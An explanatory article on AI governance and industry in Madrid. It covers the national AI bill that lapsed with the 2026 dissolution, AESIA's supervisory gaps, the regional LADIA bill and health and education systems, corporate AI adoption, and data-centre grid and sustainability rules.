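# Artificial intelligence in Madrid: government, industry and the AI safety community

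## How national AI policy is made in Madrid

Madrid is the capital of Spain and the seat of three governments that make decisions about artificial intelligence (AI). The national government drafts the country's AI laws and negotiates on them in Brussels. The government of the Comunidad de Madrid, the autonomous region around the capital, runs public hospitals, schools and its own administration, and answers to a regional parliament, the Asamblea. The city council runs local services such as traffic management and the municipal police. Many of Spain's largest companies have their headquarters in or near the city, which also has a cluster of data centres around it and a small community working on AI safety, the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm. The national AI supervisor, however, is in A Coruña, on the north-west coast, and the two Spanish "AI factories",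 EU-backed computing centres, are in Barcelona and Galicia.

The constitution reserves some powers for the national government, including those over telecommunications, public security, the courts and the basic conditions that guarantee citizens equal rights across the country. The government relied on those powers in the national AI bill, which the Congreso de los Diputados, the lower house of parliament, published as *Proyecto de Ley Orgánica para el buen uso y la gobernanza* (2026). The government also accepted that regions organise their own institutions, so the bill's chapter on good use of AI inside public bodies covered only the national administration. The Comunidad de Madrid can therefore write its own law for its institutions, as it is doing with a bill known as LADIA, and the city council can set rules for its own departments.

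All three governments must comply with the AI Act, the European Union's regulation on AI, which applies directly in every member state. The Act bans a short list of uses, imposes duties on "high-risk" systems (for example those that select job applicants or control critical infrastructure) and requires transparency from some others. The European Commission supervises general-purpose models, the large models behind chatbots. Each member state must name at least one market surveillance authority, which inspects AI systems on sale or in use, and at least one notifying authority, which approves and monitors the organisations that certify such systems. It must also set penalties and open a regulatory sandbox, a supervised setting in which companies test a system against the rules before selling it.

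### The Secretariat of State

The Secretaría de Estado de Digitalización e Inteligencia Artificial (Secretariat of State for Digitalisation and Artificial Intelligence) is responsible for AI policy in the national government. Its head ranks just below a minister. The government of Pedro Sánchez, of the socialist party PSOE, created the Secretariat in January 2020 within the Ministry of Economic Affairs and Digital Transformation, then led by Nadia Calviño. In November 2023 Sánchez moved it to a new digital ministry, which also became responsible for the civil service a month later. José Luis Escrivá led that ministry until Óscar López replaced him in September 2024. Carme Artigas headed the Secretariat until the end of 2023, followed by Mayte Ledo and then, since later in 2024, María González Veracruz.

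*Real Decreto 210/2024* (2024), the decree on the ministry's structure published in the BOE (the official state gazette), sets out the Secretariat's legal duties. The Secretariat must promote digitalisation and ensure that people's offline rights also apply online. It writes the national digital strategy, manages grants, represents Spain abroad on digital policy and deals with industry, universities and civil society. It also oversees Red.es and AESIA, the Agencia Española de Supervisión de la Inteligencia Artificial. Red.es is the public business entity that turns the ministry's digital programmes into contracts, agreements and grants. By law, the secretary of state is its president. AESIA supervises AI systems. The secretary of state therefore promotes AI, presides over the body that spends much of the money and has the AI supervisor within her department.

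The government reorganised the Secretariat in November 2024. The BOE's *Real Decreto 1185/2024* (2024) broke up an older directorate for digitalisation and AI and focused the Directorate-General for AI on regulation, ethics, adoption by companies and public debate. It moved cybersecurity to the ministry's telecommunications branch and brought audiovisual policy into the Secretariat on the grounds that AI was changing the audiovisual sector.

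The Directorate-General for AI has two units. One carries out the national strategy, drafts regulation and supports research and adoption. The other coordinates AI plans across public administrations, helps with strategic planning and organises discussion with citizens about the technology's risks. The ministry advertised for a head of the second unit in the BOE's *Resolución de 19 de enero de 2026* (2026). The post was based in Madrid and open only to career officials with at least five years in the top civil service grade.

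### Two strategies, a sandbox and the AI Act

The main steps since 2020, with dates from the official record where one exists, are as follows:

- **2020:** the government publishes the first national AI strategy, known as ENIA, as part of a wider digital plan. It later expands the measures with money from Spain's EU recovery plan.
- **August 2023:** Royal Decree 729/2023 approves AESIA's statute.
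- **November 2023:** Royal Decree 817/2023 sets up the regulatory sandbox.
- **December 2023:** EU negotiators reach a provisional deal on the AI Act under Spain's presidency.
- **May 2024:** the cabinet approves a second strategy, with three aims: stronger foundations for AI development, wider use in companies and public bodies, and transparent and responsible AI.
- **September 2026:** Sánchez presents a further plan, called IA360.

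Spain held the rotating presidency of the Council of the EU in the second half of 2023, so it negotiated the AI Act with the European Parliament on behalf of all member governments. Artigas was a leading figure in the final talks. *Atlas de la IA en España* (2026), the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's review of its own record, lists the approval of the regulation as an achievement of that presidency. The presidency secured the political deal, but formal adoption came later, and the regulation is dated 13 June 2024.

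The government issued the sandbox decree a month before the deal on the AI Act, so it based the decree on a proposal that could still change. Twelve Spanish companies joined in 2025, when the Act was already in force. Each entered one system, in areas that included biometrics, employment, machinery and medical devices. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital calls the sandbox the first for AI in the EU. The lessons went into 16 guides for other companies. The guides are probably the most useful product of this period for smaller companies that must now work out what "high-risk" entails in practice.

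The ministry also finances ALIA, a family of open models trained in Spanish and the country's co-official languages, and funds regional AI projects through a programme called RETECH. Its laboratory, GobTechLab, has 19 projects for AI in the national administration, mostly assistants and decision-support tools. Madrid also hosted the first meeting of the United Nations' independent scientific panel on AI.

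### A scheme for small firms, from announcement to result

On 17 March 2026, González Veracruz announced a programme to give start-ups and small and medium-sized firms access to AI tools. According to the Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's *El Gobierno invertirá 40 millones de euros* (2026), the programme is meant to provide tools that fit the firms' work, so that each firm doesn't have to develop its own.

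The €40 million in funding comes from the European Regional Development Fund for 2021–2027. The ministry commits the money, and Red.es distributes it through agreements with professional and business associations, technology centres and innovation support centres, not directly to small firms. These partners may apply alone or in groups of up to five. They must cover at least 20% of their project's budget, and Red.es can put up to €12 million into each agreement. Together, the partners must produce at least 30 use cases, meaning worked applications of AI to a particular business problem, and derive from them at least 15 general models that firms in other sectors can adapt.

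Four agreements at the maximum amount would use up the budget. If the partners deliver exactly 30 use cases, each will have cost about €1.3 million in European money. That is expensive for a single application but reasonable for one that hundreds of firms use, so the scheme's value depends almost entirely on reuse. The published targets cover the number of use cases and models, but not the number of firms that adopt them.

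Five months after the announcement, the ministry listed its business programmes in the Atlas. It reported more than a million grants, worth close to €4 billion, under Kit Digital and Kit Consulting, which pay for digital tools and advice. It also reported more than 200 projects under a €105 million programme to bring AI into business processes. The ministry did not list the March scheme, which as of August 2026 had targets and a budget but no reported results.

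### AESIA in A Coruña

In 2022 the Sánchez government adopted a policy of placing new state bodies outside Madrid, to spread public jobs and institutions more evenly, and set out the procedure in Royal Decree 209/2022. Granada and other cities applied to host AESIA, and in December 2022 the cabinet picked A Coruña, a choice that had little to do with AI. The cabinet sent the new Spanish Space Agency to Seville at the same time.

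Published accounts conflict on whether AESIA can already fine anyone. El Plural's *España tiene un inspector de la IA con poder para multar* (2026) says the agency has had full power to impose fines of up to €35 million since August 2025, when the AI Act's chapter on penalties began to apply. But the chapter leaves it to each state to write the detailed rules, and in Spain a public body can punish only offences that a statute defines. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital's press release on the national AI bill, *El Gobierno aprueba el proyecto de ley que garantizará una supervisión humana* (2026), makes this point, and the government repeated it in the bill's explanatory text. Parliament never passed the bill. The ministry's reading is stronger, and on that reading AESIA can advise, publish guidance and run test environments but has no Spanish list of offences and fines to enforce.

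The decisions that shape AESIA's work are still made in Madrid. The ministry drafts the rules and proposes which authority supervises what, and the cabinet decides.

### The national AI bill

The government tried to fill these gaps with a national AI bill, formally a bill on the good use and governance of AI. The cabinet approved a first draft in March 2025 and, as esmartcity.es (2025) reported, chose an urgent procedure for it, but the final version still took until 26 May 2026. On 8 June the lower house sent the bill to its committee on the economy, trade and digital transformation, and gave members until 30 June to propose amendments.

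Most of its 41 articles concern who supervises and who pays. The government chose to spread supervision among bodies that already know each field:

| Supervisor under the bill | Seat | Main responsibilities |
|---|---|---|
| AESIA | A Coruña | Bans on manipulation, exploitation of vulnerable people, social scoring and emotion recognition at work or school; high-risk systems in critical infrastructure, education, employment and most essential services; transparency duties |
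| Data protection agency (AEPD), with regional counterparts | Madrid | Bans on mass collection of facial images and on biometric sorting by traits such as race or religion; most other biometric systems; migration, asylum and borders |
| General Council of the Judiciary (CGPJ) | Madrid | Bans on crime prediction from personal profiles and on most live biometric identification by police; high-risk systems in policing and the courts |
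| Bank of Spain and the securities regulator (CNMV) | Madrid | Credit scoring by the firms each of them supervises |
| Directorate-General for Insurance and Pension Funds | Madrid | Risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance |
| Directorate-General for AI | Madrid | Approval and monitoring of the organisations that certify high-risk systems |

Existing product regulators would have kept responsibility for AI in goods such as toys, machinery and medical devices, and AESIA would have stepped in if one of them reported that it lacked the means. AESIA was also to handle any case without a supervisor, act as the contact point for the other authorities and receive complaints from the public. AESIA, the lead agency, is in Galicia, but every other national body in the table is based in Madrid.

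Penalties followed the ceilings in the AI Act. Very serious offences, such as using a banned system or failing to report a serious incident, carried fines of up to €35 million or 7% of turnover. Minor offences, such as giving an authority an incomplete reply, carried fines of up to €500,000 or 0.5% of turnover. Fines for most breaches of the rules on high-risk systems fell in between. Authorities could also order a company to disconnect a system that posed an unacceptable risk to people. Public bodies faced milder penalties, in the form of warnings and corrective measures. This was a significant exception because governments use a lot of high-risk AI.

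The bill added some duties for the national administration that the AI Act does not require. The government would have had to keep an inventory of the AI systems it uses in administrative procedures, whatever their level of risk, and appoint AI delegates to coordinate compliance and advise on purchases. A hospital run by the Comunidad de Madrid would have had to obey the AI Act but would not have had to appear in the inventory. But the bill would also have reinforced the confidentiality of the algorithms that the tax authorities use against fraud.

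The division of supervisors raises a question about their independence. EU law requires especially independent supervisors for AI in policing, border control and the courts, and the government gave this as its reason for turning to the AEPD and the CGPJ. AESIA, which would have overseen employment, education and most essential services, belongs to the ministry that promotes and funds AI. ElHuffPost's *Así es la ley con la que el Gobierno quiere regular* (2026) reported in June that the bill worried Spain's highest data protection authority and quoted the warning that society "must be vigilant".

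### The dissolution of parliament and the election of November 2026

On 5 October 2026, three days after the lower house rejected two of his government's decrees on rented housing, Sánchez called a general election for 29 November. The dissolution of parliament took effect the next day and ended the AI bill's passage, as González Senosiain (2026) states in *La IA ya no está en el horizonte*, an essay for the small research site AIthropology Lab. Civio, a non-profit that monitors the state gazette, counted 89 government bills in progress at the dissolution in *Estas son las leyes en tramitación que caen* (2026), all of which must start again in the new parliament. El Plural's *La herencia recibida del 29-N* (2026) listed fourteen initiatives that survive the election, and none is a government bill; all are reforms of regional statutes, proposals from regional parliaments or citizens' initiatives.

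Spain had already missed the AI Act's deadline of 2 August 2025 for member states to name their authorities and set penalties. It had created a dedicated AI agency before then, but still had no statute for the agency to apply. The Act's own prohibitions and duties bind companies regardless, and other Spanish rules continue to apply. Since 2021 employers have had to tell workers' representatives how algorithms influence decisions about jobs and conditions. González Senosiain points out that a rule requiring companies to explain such algorithms in writing took effect on the day Sánchez called the election. The government could also still act by decree, as it did on 20 November with new conditions for data centres.

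The right won the election. In the first count the conservative Partido Popular (PP) took 133 of the 350 seats in the lower house, the PSOE 116 and Vox, a party further to the right, 52. Officials count votes from abroad some days later, and these can still shift a seat from one party to another. *Claves del 29N* (Flores, Gutiérrez and Galán, 2026), an analysis for the public broadcaster RTVE, concluded that the PP and Vox together have a wide majority and that the PP's leader, Alberto Núñez Feijóo, will be able to govern. RTVE also reported that Sánchez was stepping down.

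Until a new prime minister takes office, the outgoing cabinet stays on as a caretaker. Spanish law bars a caretaker government from sending bills to parliament, so the AI bill cannot return before then. Parts of the bill had the rank of organic law, which needs an absolute majority of 176 in the lower house. The PP and Vox have 185 seats on the first count, so a majority would be easier to reach than it was under Sánchez. Spain's obligation to the EU remains, so the new government will have to revive the text or write another. Reorganising the ministry does not require a vote in parliament. Sánchez created the present one by royal decree in 2023, and his successor can merge, rename or close the Secretariat of State in the same way.

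## How the regional government and the city council use and regulate AI

The national election does not interrupt AI policy in the Comunidad de Madrid, because the region has its own budget and the PP has held an absolute majority in its Asamblea since 2023. The government of regional president Isabel Díaz Ayuso, also of the PP, already uses AI in hospitals, schools and courts, and its LADIA bill would set rules for that use.

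### Who decides in the Comunidad de Madrid

The Consejería de Digitalización, the regional digitalisation ministry, sets the regional government's AI policy under its minister, Miguel López-Valverde. The Comunidad de Madrid (2025) proposed a budget of €534 million for the ministry in 2026. Of this, €391 million was for Madrid Digital, the agency that plans and runs most of the administration's computer systems. The government earmarked €23 million, about 4% of the total, for AI projects. Some other items also fund AI, such as the €9.1 million for a health service contact centre where conversational AI is to handle appointments and queries.

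In May 2024 the regional government created an AI office, the Oficina Técnica de Impulso de la Inteligencia Artificial. López-Valverde chairs it and every regional ministry has a representative, esmartcity.es reported, and Microsoft's Spanish subsidiary joined as a strategic partner. The office looks for promising pilot projects, catalogues them and helps departments put them into service. It also checks that the projects comply with the law, so the same people both promote and control AI, as they do in the national government.

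The regional government also gets outside views from its advisory council on digital transformation and from a regional AI cluster, a network aimed mainly at business. It strengthened the council in March 2026 through a decree in the BOCM (2026), the regional gazette. The cluster helped organise a forum in June 2026 where López-Valverde argued for gradual adoption with attention to security and transparency, as the Comunidad de Madrid (2026) reported.

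### What the 220 use cases are

On 11 February 2026 the digitalisation ministry told the regional cabinet that the administration had 220 AI use cases, of which 96 were in operation (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026). Health accounted for 130 of them, with 77 in operation, and the digitalisation ministry for 28, with eight in operation. The ministries responsible for justice and for the environment had ten each, "of which eight" were in operation. The eight is presumably a joint figure, because eight each would bring the total for the four ministries to 101, more than the 96 reported for the whole administration.

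The government did not define "use case". It used the term interchangeably with "pilot project" and "prototype", and applied it to anything from a tool that sorts files to one that helps diagnose cancer. The number of use cases is therefore a poor measure of how much the administration relies on AI. In May the Comunidad de Madrid (2026) reported almost 200 use cases, with 102 in operation, 76 of them in health. The total had fallen by about 20 in three months, possibly because departments dropped or merged some pilots.

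The government says it assesses every system in service for compliance with the AI Act, fundamental rights and security. It also reports that court procedures take 20% less time and that 161 software robots save 192,000 hours a year, and it forecasts that each teacher will save about 40 hours a year. It published these figures without a method or an error rate, and they are not an evaluation of results. An evaluation of a diagnostic tool, for example, would have to show at least how many cases the tool found and missed, and how doctors performed without it.

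The Comunidad de Madrid's *Memoria extendida del análisis de impacto normativo del Anteproyecto de Ley* (2026), the impact report on LADIA, gave a less positive account than the February announcement, which had referred to technological maturity. The report listed data divided among departments, incompatible systems and difficulty in taking AI projects beyond the pilot stage.

Ayuso announced several more projects on 10 September 2026, in the Asamblea's annual debate on the state of the region. AIthropology Lab's *La IA ya ha entrado en Madrid. La política todavía está llegando* (2026), a critical essay, examined her speech and the plans behind it. The main systems stood as follows:

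| System | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SERMAS GPT | Support for clinical staff in the public health service | In operation by February 2026 |
| Prostate cancer tool | Early diagnosis from MRI scans | In operation, first at the Ramón y Cajal hospital and then across the public network |
| Buscador 360º | Search of 60 million court documents and more than 500,000 transcribed videos | In operation by February 2026 |
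| EducaMadrid tools | Personalised teaching material and less paperwork for teachers | In operation by February 2026 |
| CRON-IA | Detection of changes in patients with chronic diseases | Announced |
| Virtual education card | Recommendations on schools and study paths | Announced |
| 30 AI agents | Help within Cuenta Digital, the residents' online account | Announced in September 2026 |

### CRON-IA and chronic patients

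CRON-IA is part of a digital health plan for 2026–2028 worth more than €336 million. The region wants it to analyse health data on about two million people with chronic diseases, more than a quarter of the population. The system would warn of possible changes in a patient's condition related to diabetes, high blood pressure, chronic lung disease, heart failure or cognitive decline. A related project, PREVEN-IA, would combine clinical, genetic, laboratory and imaging data in "digital twins", computer models of patients on which doctors could simulate treatments.

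López-Valverde's general position is that professionals make the final decision. According to the Comunidad de Madrid (2026), he added in May 2026 that the administration has review protocols for cases where AI gives inconclusive answers. They help less when an answer seems conclusive but is wrong. CRON-IA could raise an alarm about a stable patient or miss one who is getting worse. If it wrongly flagged 1% of two million patients in a year, 20,000 people would get calls, appointments or tests they did not need. A doctor can correct a false alarm by examining the patient, but a missed case is harder to correct because the doctor has no warning to review and the patient depends on ordinary appointments.

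In its essay, AIthropology Lab asks how the region will measure false positives, whether the system works equally well for different social groups, and whether patients can find out why it classed them as at risk. It also asks who will audit the developer and who will be responsible for mistakes. It notes that the debate in the Asamblea barely addressed these questions. The lab accepts that such systems may improve diagnosis and save doctors' time, and sees that as a reason to discuss them more.

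### The virtual education card

The Tarjeta Virtual Educativa (virtual education card) is to work in two stages. It would first recommend schools based on a family's circumstances and a pupil's academic profile. Later it would analyse each pupil's strengths and difficulties and suggest a study path, including whether to take the Bachillerato (the academic route to university) or vocational training.

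The card would give advice but would not assign places. Official advice at 15 or 16 can still affect a whole career, and mistakes would be harder to detect than in medicine, where a test can show that a health warning was wrong. A pupil who follows a recommendation into vocational training never finds out how the other route would have gone.

AIthropology Lab is mainly concerned about what the system would learn from earlier pupils. Their results reflect ability and effort, but also income, neighbourhood and school. If pupils from poorer districts more often went into vocational training, the model could learn to recommend it to others from the same districts, even without income data. In its essay, the lab does not predict this outcome but asks how the region would detect it, whether families could see the reasons for a recommendation and challenge it, and how much weight a teacher's judgement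 would carry.

One practical check would be to compare recommendations for pupils with similar marks but different incomes, sexes, disabilities or origins, and to publish the results before the card reaches families. The AI Act may require much of this work, because it classifies as high-risk some systems that assess what level of education a person can access. The card's final design will determine whether it is one of them. New York's public schools have been more cautious, and in September 2026 they suspended generative AI use by younger pupils for a year, which affects about 600,000 children.

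### LADIA

The regional government opened a public consultation on LADIA in November 2025. In February the Comunidad de Madrid (2026) still planned to send the bill to the Asamblea by the end of June. It published a full draft in May, took comments for fifteen working days and approved the bill on 9 September, according to Gacetín Madrid's *El Gobierno de Ayuso aprueba la primera Ley de Administración Digital* (2026). The latest reported step is the bill's referral to the Asamblea. The PP can pass it without other parties, but the bill will lapse, as the national one did, if it isn't passed before the regional election due in May 2027.

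The September announcement promised transparency, supervision and a right for people to know how the administration used AI in decisions such as whether to award them a grant. The details are in the May draft, the Comunidad de Madrid's *Anteproyecto de Ley de la administración digital e inteligencia artificial*. Its 51 articles cover the regional administration and its public bodies, and place few duties on private companies.

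**Approval of new systems.** Under the draft, a department that wants to introduce an AI system must first write a project proposal explaining the system's purpose, legality, data and level of risk. The AI office then has fifteen days to issue a binding report. The department makes the final decision and is responsible for the result. This seems to mean that the office can stop a system but cannot force a department to adopt one.

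**Human oversight.** Staff must be able to understand a system's limits, detect odd or biased results, intervene in a decision and switch the system off. The public body remains legally responsible, however automated the process is. The draft leaves it to later regulations to define the levels of impact and the kind of oversight each requires.

**Transparency.** The AI office would keep a register with each system's purpose, supplier, start date, risk level, data and measures against bias. The draft requires this information to be accessible and easy to understand, but does not specify where the government must publish it. When a department uses AI in an administrative procedure, its written decision would also have to include the system's proposed solution, the criteria and the data. This would help someone refused a grant, but probably not a patient flagged by CRON-IA, because a medical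 warning is not normally an administrative decision.

Before automating a decision, a department must analyse the effects on people's rights. It must then publish a description of how the process works and how to appeal. The wording is weaker where the automation involves AI. Departments must take bias and transparency into account "whenever technically feasible", and the draft only encourages assessments of discriminatory bias.

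An ethics committee of officials and independent experts in law, technology and ethics would advise on the results of impact assessments. It would belong to the digitalisation ministry, its members would be unpaid and it could not block a system. A separate AI council, chaired by the digitalisation minister, would approve the region's AI strategy.

**Compulsory online procedures.** National law already obliges companies and some professionals to deal with the administration online. LADIA would let the regional government extend this duty by regulation, for particular procedures, to groups of individuals with "sufficient capacity". *Madrid podrá obligar a tramitar online* (Torres Valdés, 2026) highlighted this power in October. It could affect older people most, depending on which groups the government chooses. When Cuenta Digital had more than 890,000 registered users, only about 53,000 of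 them were over 60. The draft promises training and keeps in-person channels, but the regulations will determine who can still use them.

### Objections to the bill and the government's replies

Some of the most specific criticism came from the region's own budget directorate, which asked in February for a fuller impact report and found that the first reply did not meet its request (Comunidad de Madrid, 2026). The May version of the report estimates the cost at just over €7 million, made up of €6 million between 2026 and 2028 for platforms, automation and the register, and €1.09 million for a year's pay for an AI office of 13 people. A second year of salaries would take the total above €8 million. Officials wrote that they could not quantify the savings in paperwork. The report also lists the law as having no effect on the region's spending, which contradicts its own figures.

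In the Comunidad de Madrid's *Informe de adecuación sobre el Borrador del Anteproyecto de Ley* (2026), the AI office found an earlier draft legally sound but suggested stricter conditions for suppliers, who would have to accept audits, hand over technical documentation, keep logs of what their systems do and report serious incidents without delay. It also proposed regular tests of performance and bias. The May draft includes auditability among its principles and requires departments to report problems to the digitalisation ministry, but it has no article on what suppliers must provide. This is a serious gap because the administration buys much of its technology from outside.

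The May draft does not separate promotion from supervision, although the office also praised the bill for doing so. The same office would support AI projects, assess their risks and issue the binding report on them, from within the ministry that wants more AI. The draft has no penalties either, so enforcement would depend on that ministry, the courts and the authorities that apply the AI Act and data protection law.

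The government responds to worries about AI mainly by pointing to human supervision, which it says is why LADIA will not eliminate any public jobs and why officials and doctors will remain responsible for decisions. It also says the technology will save people time, with a target of five minutes for an administrative procedure. Ayuso is wary of heavy rules, and in October 2026 she called for "ajustada" (measured) regulation of technology with a human purpose (Torres Valdés, 2026, *Ayuso pide regular la tecnología con propósito humano*). None of this addresses the narrower complaints about supplier audits and the AI office's double role.

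### Mistral, the sovereign cloud and the AI factory

In May 2026 López-Valverde announced a regional centre of excellence for AI, with what he called the first "sovereign cloud" for AI in any Spanish region. The administration would store and process its data and run its models on this cloud, under European rules. The centre would also manage specialised computing, including a quantum computer planned for the Universidad Politécnica.

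Ten days later, he presented a joint project with the French AI company Mistral at its conference in Paris. Mistral's most advanced models will power a tool that simulates the region's population growth, so that every ministry can plan infrastructure and services. The region expects the design to give it security, continuity of service and technological autonomy. Using a European supplier reduces its dependence on American companies such as Microsoft, but full autonomy would depend on whether the region could keep the tool running, or move it to another model, if the partnership ended. The announcement did not include a price, contract length or launch date.

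In September, Ayuso added plans for an "AI factory" with €50 million in funding. It is a regional project, not one of Spain's two EU-backed AI factories. The sum is more than twice what the region set aside for AI projects in its 2026 budget, so the factory would considerably expand the region's AI spending if the money arrives.

### The dispute over national money

In January 2026 Óscar López, then the national digital minister and also leader of the PSOE in Madrid, claimed that the region had received more than €1.5 billion from his ministry for AI and digitalisation. The money came from Spain's EU recovery plan. *Óscar López defiende que Madrid ha recibido 1.500 millones de euros* (Ministerio para la Transformación Digital, 2026) shows that the figure covers much more than AI, including 5G coverage, the modernisation of data centres and more than 36,000 laptops and tablets for pupils from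 poorer families.

The AI spending that the ministry itemised is about 1% of the headline figure. Through its RETECH programme, the ministry put €41.7 million into three projects in which Madrid takes part. One of them, on AI in industry, brought the region about €14.6 million. Of this, €5.8 million paid for a data and AI platform for companies, and €8.8 million went in grants to 85 small and medium-sized firms, an average of about €104,000 each.

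Three months earlier, the regional government's budget presentation had listed among its own programmes an online marketplace of AI tools and €5 million to bring AI to 150 smaller firms. It did not mention national funding. The two governments may partly be describing the same work, since the ministry finances the platform, the industry association IndesIA develops it and the Comunidad de Madrid carries out the project.

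### The city council

Under the May draft, LADIA would apply to the Ayuntamiento de Madrid, the city council, only if the council chose to join by agreement. The draft also preserves the region's existing powers over municipalities with fewer than 20,000 inhabitants, but the capital has more than three million. If the council joined, it could use AI tools that the region has already adopted, but it would also have to follow LADIA's rules on registration, oversight and written reasons. The AI Act and data protection law would bind it either way.

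The Ayuntamiento de Madrid, the city council, uses AI in social care. In a leaflet on its services, it describes PALOMA, an AI project to prevent unwanted loneliness, and municipal telecare, which it provides with private companies to support people at home and elsewhere. Volunteers visit the council's centres for older people every week to help older people with online procedures. This help would matter more if the regional government required people to complete more of its procedures online.

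PALOMA involves far fewer medical risks than CRON-IA, but loneliness is harder to measure than blood pressure. A system meant to detect it may miss people who have little contact with public services, who are often the most isolated, and may draw unwelcome attention to people who live alone but are not lonely. Social workers and relatives would still have to judge who wants company.

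## Companies, cloud computing and the limits of the electricity grid

Madrid's public administrations and the large firms headquartered in the region buy much of their AI from private companies. Google, Microsoft and Amazon run their Spanish businesses from offices in or near the capital, where their staff mainly sell and support products and deal with government. Amazon also employs software engineers in the city. Google put its Spanish cybersecurity centre in Málaga, and Microsoft chose Barcelona for an AI research hub. OpenAI supplies BBVA and Santander, and Mistral has an agreement with the regional government.

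### How companies use AI

In early 2025, 30.1% of companies with at least ten employees in the Comunidad de Madrid used AI, compared with 21.1% in Spain as a whole, according to a survey by the national statistics institute. The region's many technology, consulting and financial firms probably explain part of the gap. The survey counts a firm that uses one translation tool the same as a bank that has rebuilt its call centres, so it measures how many companies use AI but not how much they use it.

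BBVA, which has its operational headquarters in the north of the city, started with 3,000 ChatGPT licences in 2024 and later expanded to 11,000. In December 2025 it said it would extend the tool to all 120,000 employees worldwide. The bank reported that users saved almost three hours a week on routine work. The first users were probably keener than average, so the time saved per person may fall as other staff join.

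Santander, based in Boadilla del Monte, just outside Madrid, uses AI to analyse about 10 million customer calls a year in Spain and update customer records automatically. In 2025 the bank said this saved more than 100,000 staff hours a year. That is about 36 seconds per call, which is plausible for a tool that replaces note-taking.

The telecoms company Telefónica launched its assistant Aura in six countries at once in 2018 to answer customers' questions about bills, data use and television. It is an older kind of deployment than the banks', and its reach is little indication of how many problems it solves without a human agent.

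Madrid's start-ups mostly apply AI to particular fields rather than train their own large models. Savana, co-founded by a neurologist, extracts information from the free text of medical records for research. Clarity AI rates companies and investment funds on their social and environmental effects. Luzia offers a general assistant that people can use in WhatsApp, and relies largely on other companies' models.

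### Cloud regions and data centres

Most of these firms rent their computing. A cloud region is a group of data centres in one area from which a cloud company sells computing to customers, and four large providers have opened one in Madrid:

| Provider | Location | Opened |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Madrid | May 2022 |
| Oracle | Madrid | September 2022 |
| Amazon | Aragón | November 2022 |
| IBM | Madrid | June 2023 |
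| Microsoft | Madrid | Mid-2024 |

Amazon, the largest cloud company in the world, chose Aragón, about 300 km north-east of Madrid, for its Spanish data centres. Its customers in Madrid notice little difference, because the extra distance adds only a few thousandths of a second of delay.

A cloud region may lack the equipment to train large AI models. Ordinary data centres run websites, databases and storage on racks that draw perhaps 5 to 10 kilowatts each. A rack of the newest AI chips can draw more than 100 kilowatts and needs liquid cooling. The Ministerio para la Transformación Digital (2026) drew the same distinction in explaining "AI gigafactories", the very large computing sites that the EU plans to support. Running a finished model for customers is less demanding than training one, and existing cloud regions already do much of this work.

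Spain is bidding to host a gigafactory at Móra la Nova, in Catalonia. In June 2026 the cabinet authorised a €719 million state investment in the consortium behind the bid, according to the ministry's *El Gobierno aprueba una inversión de 719 millones de euros* (2026). Telefónica, one of Madrid's largest companies, is a member of the consortium and so is helping to plan Spain's biggest AI computing project, which would be in another region.

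Madrid still leads Spain in conventional data centre capacity. In September 2025 the Comunidad de Madrid (2025) put its share of the country's installed capacity at almost 55%, ahead of Aragón with 30% and Catalonia with 12%. Megawatt figures are harder to compare because the industry usually counts "IT power", the electricity available to the computers, while a grid permit covers the whole building, including its cooling. Forecasts from 2025 put Madrid's capacity at about 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 megawatts (MW), by 2030, but they predate the new national rules and assumed that developers could get the electricity.

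### How a data centre gets electricity

A developer needs land, planning permission and a grid connection permit, and the permit is often the hardest to get. The process has five main steps:

1. The developer deposits a financial guarantee. A decree-law of 2023 set it at €40 per kilowatt for large consumers, so a 20 MW data centre would put down €800,000.
2. It asks for a stated amount of power at a particular point on the network. Red Eléctrica runs the high-voltage transmission grid, and subsidiaries of Iberdrola and Naturgy run most of the local networks in the region.
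3. The network company studies whether its lines and substations can carry the load. If they can, it grants access for that amount and sets the technical conditions and the cost of the connection.
4. If the network is too weak, someone has to reinforce it before the centre can draw its full power.
5. The developer builds the centre, signs a supply contract and connects before the permit expires.

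Projects tend to stall at the third and fourth steps. A company can build a data centre in about two years, but a new high-voltage line may take much longer because it crosses several municipalities and many private plots. In May, for example, the BOE (2026) published a correction to the approval for more capacity on a 400-kilovolt line through Moraleja de Enmedio, Arroyomolinos and Móstoles, south-west of the capital. The work includes moving part of the route, and the government had to declare it of public utility, which allows compulsory purchase of land.

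Data centres compete for this capacity with factories, transport and new housing. A 20 MW centre running constantly uses as much electricity in a year as 50,000 homes, at 3,500 kilowatt hours per home. In March 2026 the government changed who gets capacity first, through a decree-law on the energy crisis in the Middle East. The law firm Andersen (2026) noted that the new rules favour "high-priority" consumers and that data centres are not initially among them. A data centre has to wait if housing or industry qualifies for priority at the same full substation.

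The same decree-law introduced flexible access, under which a consumer connects sooner but draws power only when the network has spare capacity. This could suit training an AI model, which a company can pause and resume, much better than running a bank's payment system.

### What the data centre decree requires

The BOE's *Real Decreto-ley 7/2026* (2026) also required the government to set sustainability conditions for data centres. The government had consulted on a very different draft in 2025. It published a new one in August 2026, revised it in October and approved the final text, Royal Decree 1032/2026, on 20 November, nine days before the general election.

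The decree applies to data centres with at least 10 MW of access power, according to *España activa el nuevo marco de centros de datos* (2026), a summary by BOE sin paja, a site that explains the official gazettes. Buildings with the same owner and location count as one, so a developer cannot avoid the rules by splitting a project. Data centres for defence, civil protection, public security and critical operators are exempt. The August draft set the threshold at 1 MW, and raising it to 10 MW exempts many smaller centres that serve local companies.

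The main energy rule requires a data centre to cover 80% of its consumption with additional renewable energy, meaning energy from new plants, and to match 80% of its consumption with renewable generation hour by hour. Under the August draft, according to the solar industry publication pv Europe, each new megawatt of consumption needed a megawatt of renewable capacity no more than 18 months old, either on site or through a long-term purchase contract.

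Two efficiency limits also apply until an EU labelling system arrives, which the government expects in August 2027. Power usage effectiveness (PUE), the centre's total energy divided by the energy its computers use, may not exceed 1.25, so a centre that draws 20 MW must get at least 16 MW to its computers. Water usage effectiveness may not exceed 0.1, which ECOticias' *Los grandes centros de datos tendrán que gastar menos agua y energía* (2026) calculated as about 100 litres per megawatt hour. Saving water makes the energy limit harder to meet in a Madrid summer, because dry cooling takes more electricity than evaporating water.

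The last set of duties concerns "digital sovereignty". Data and backups from public bodies' most sensitive systems, those in the top category of the national security scheme, must stay in the EU or the wider European Economic Area. Operators must also limit access from other countries and protect the data against foreign legal demands. This matters for the American cloud companies in Madrid because they have to obey US courts even when their servers are in the region.

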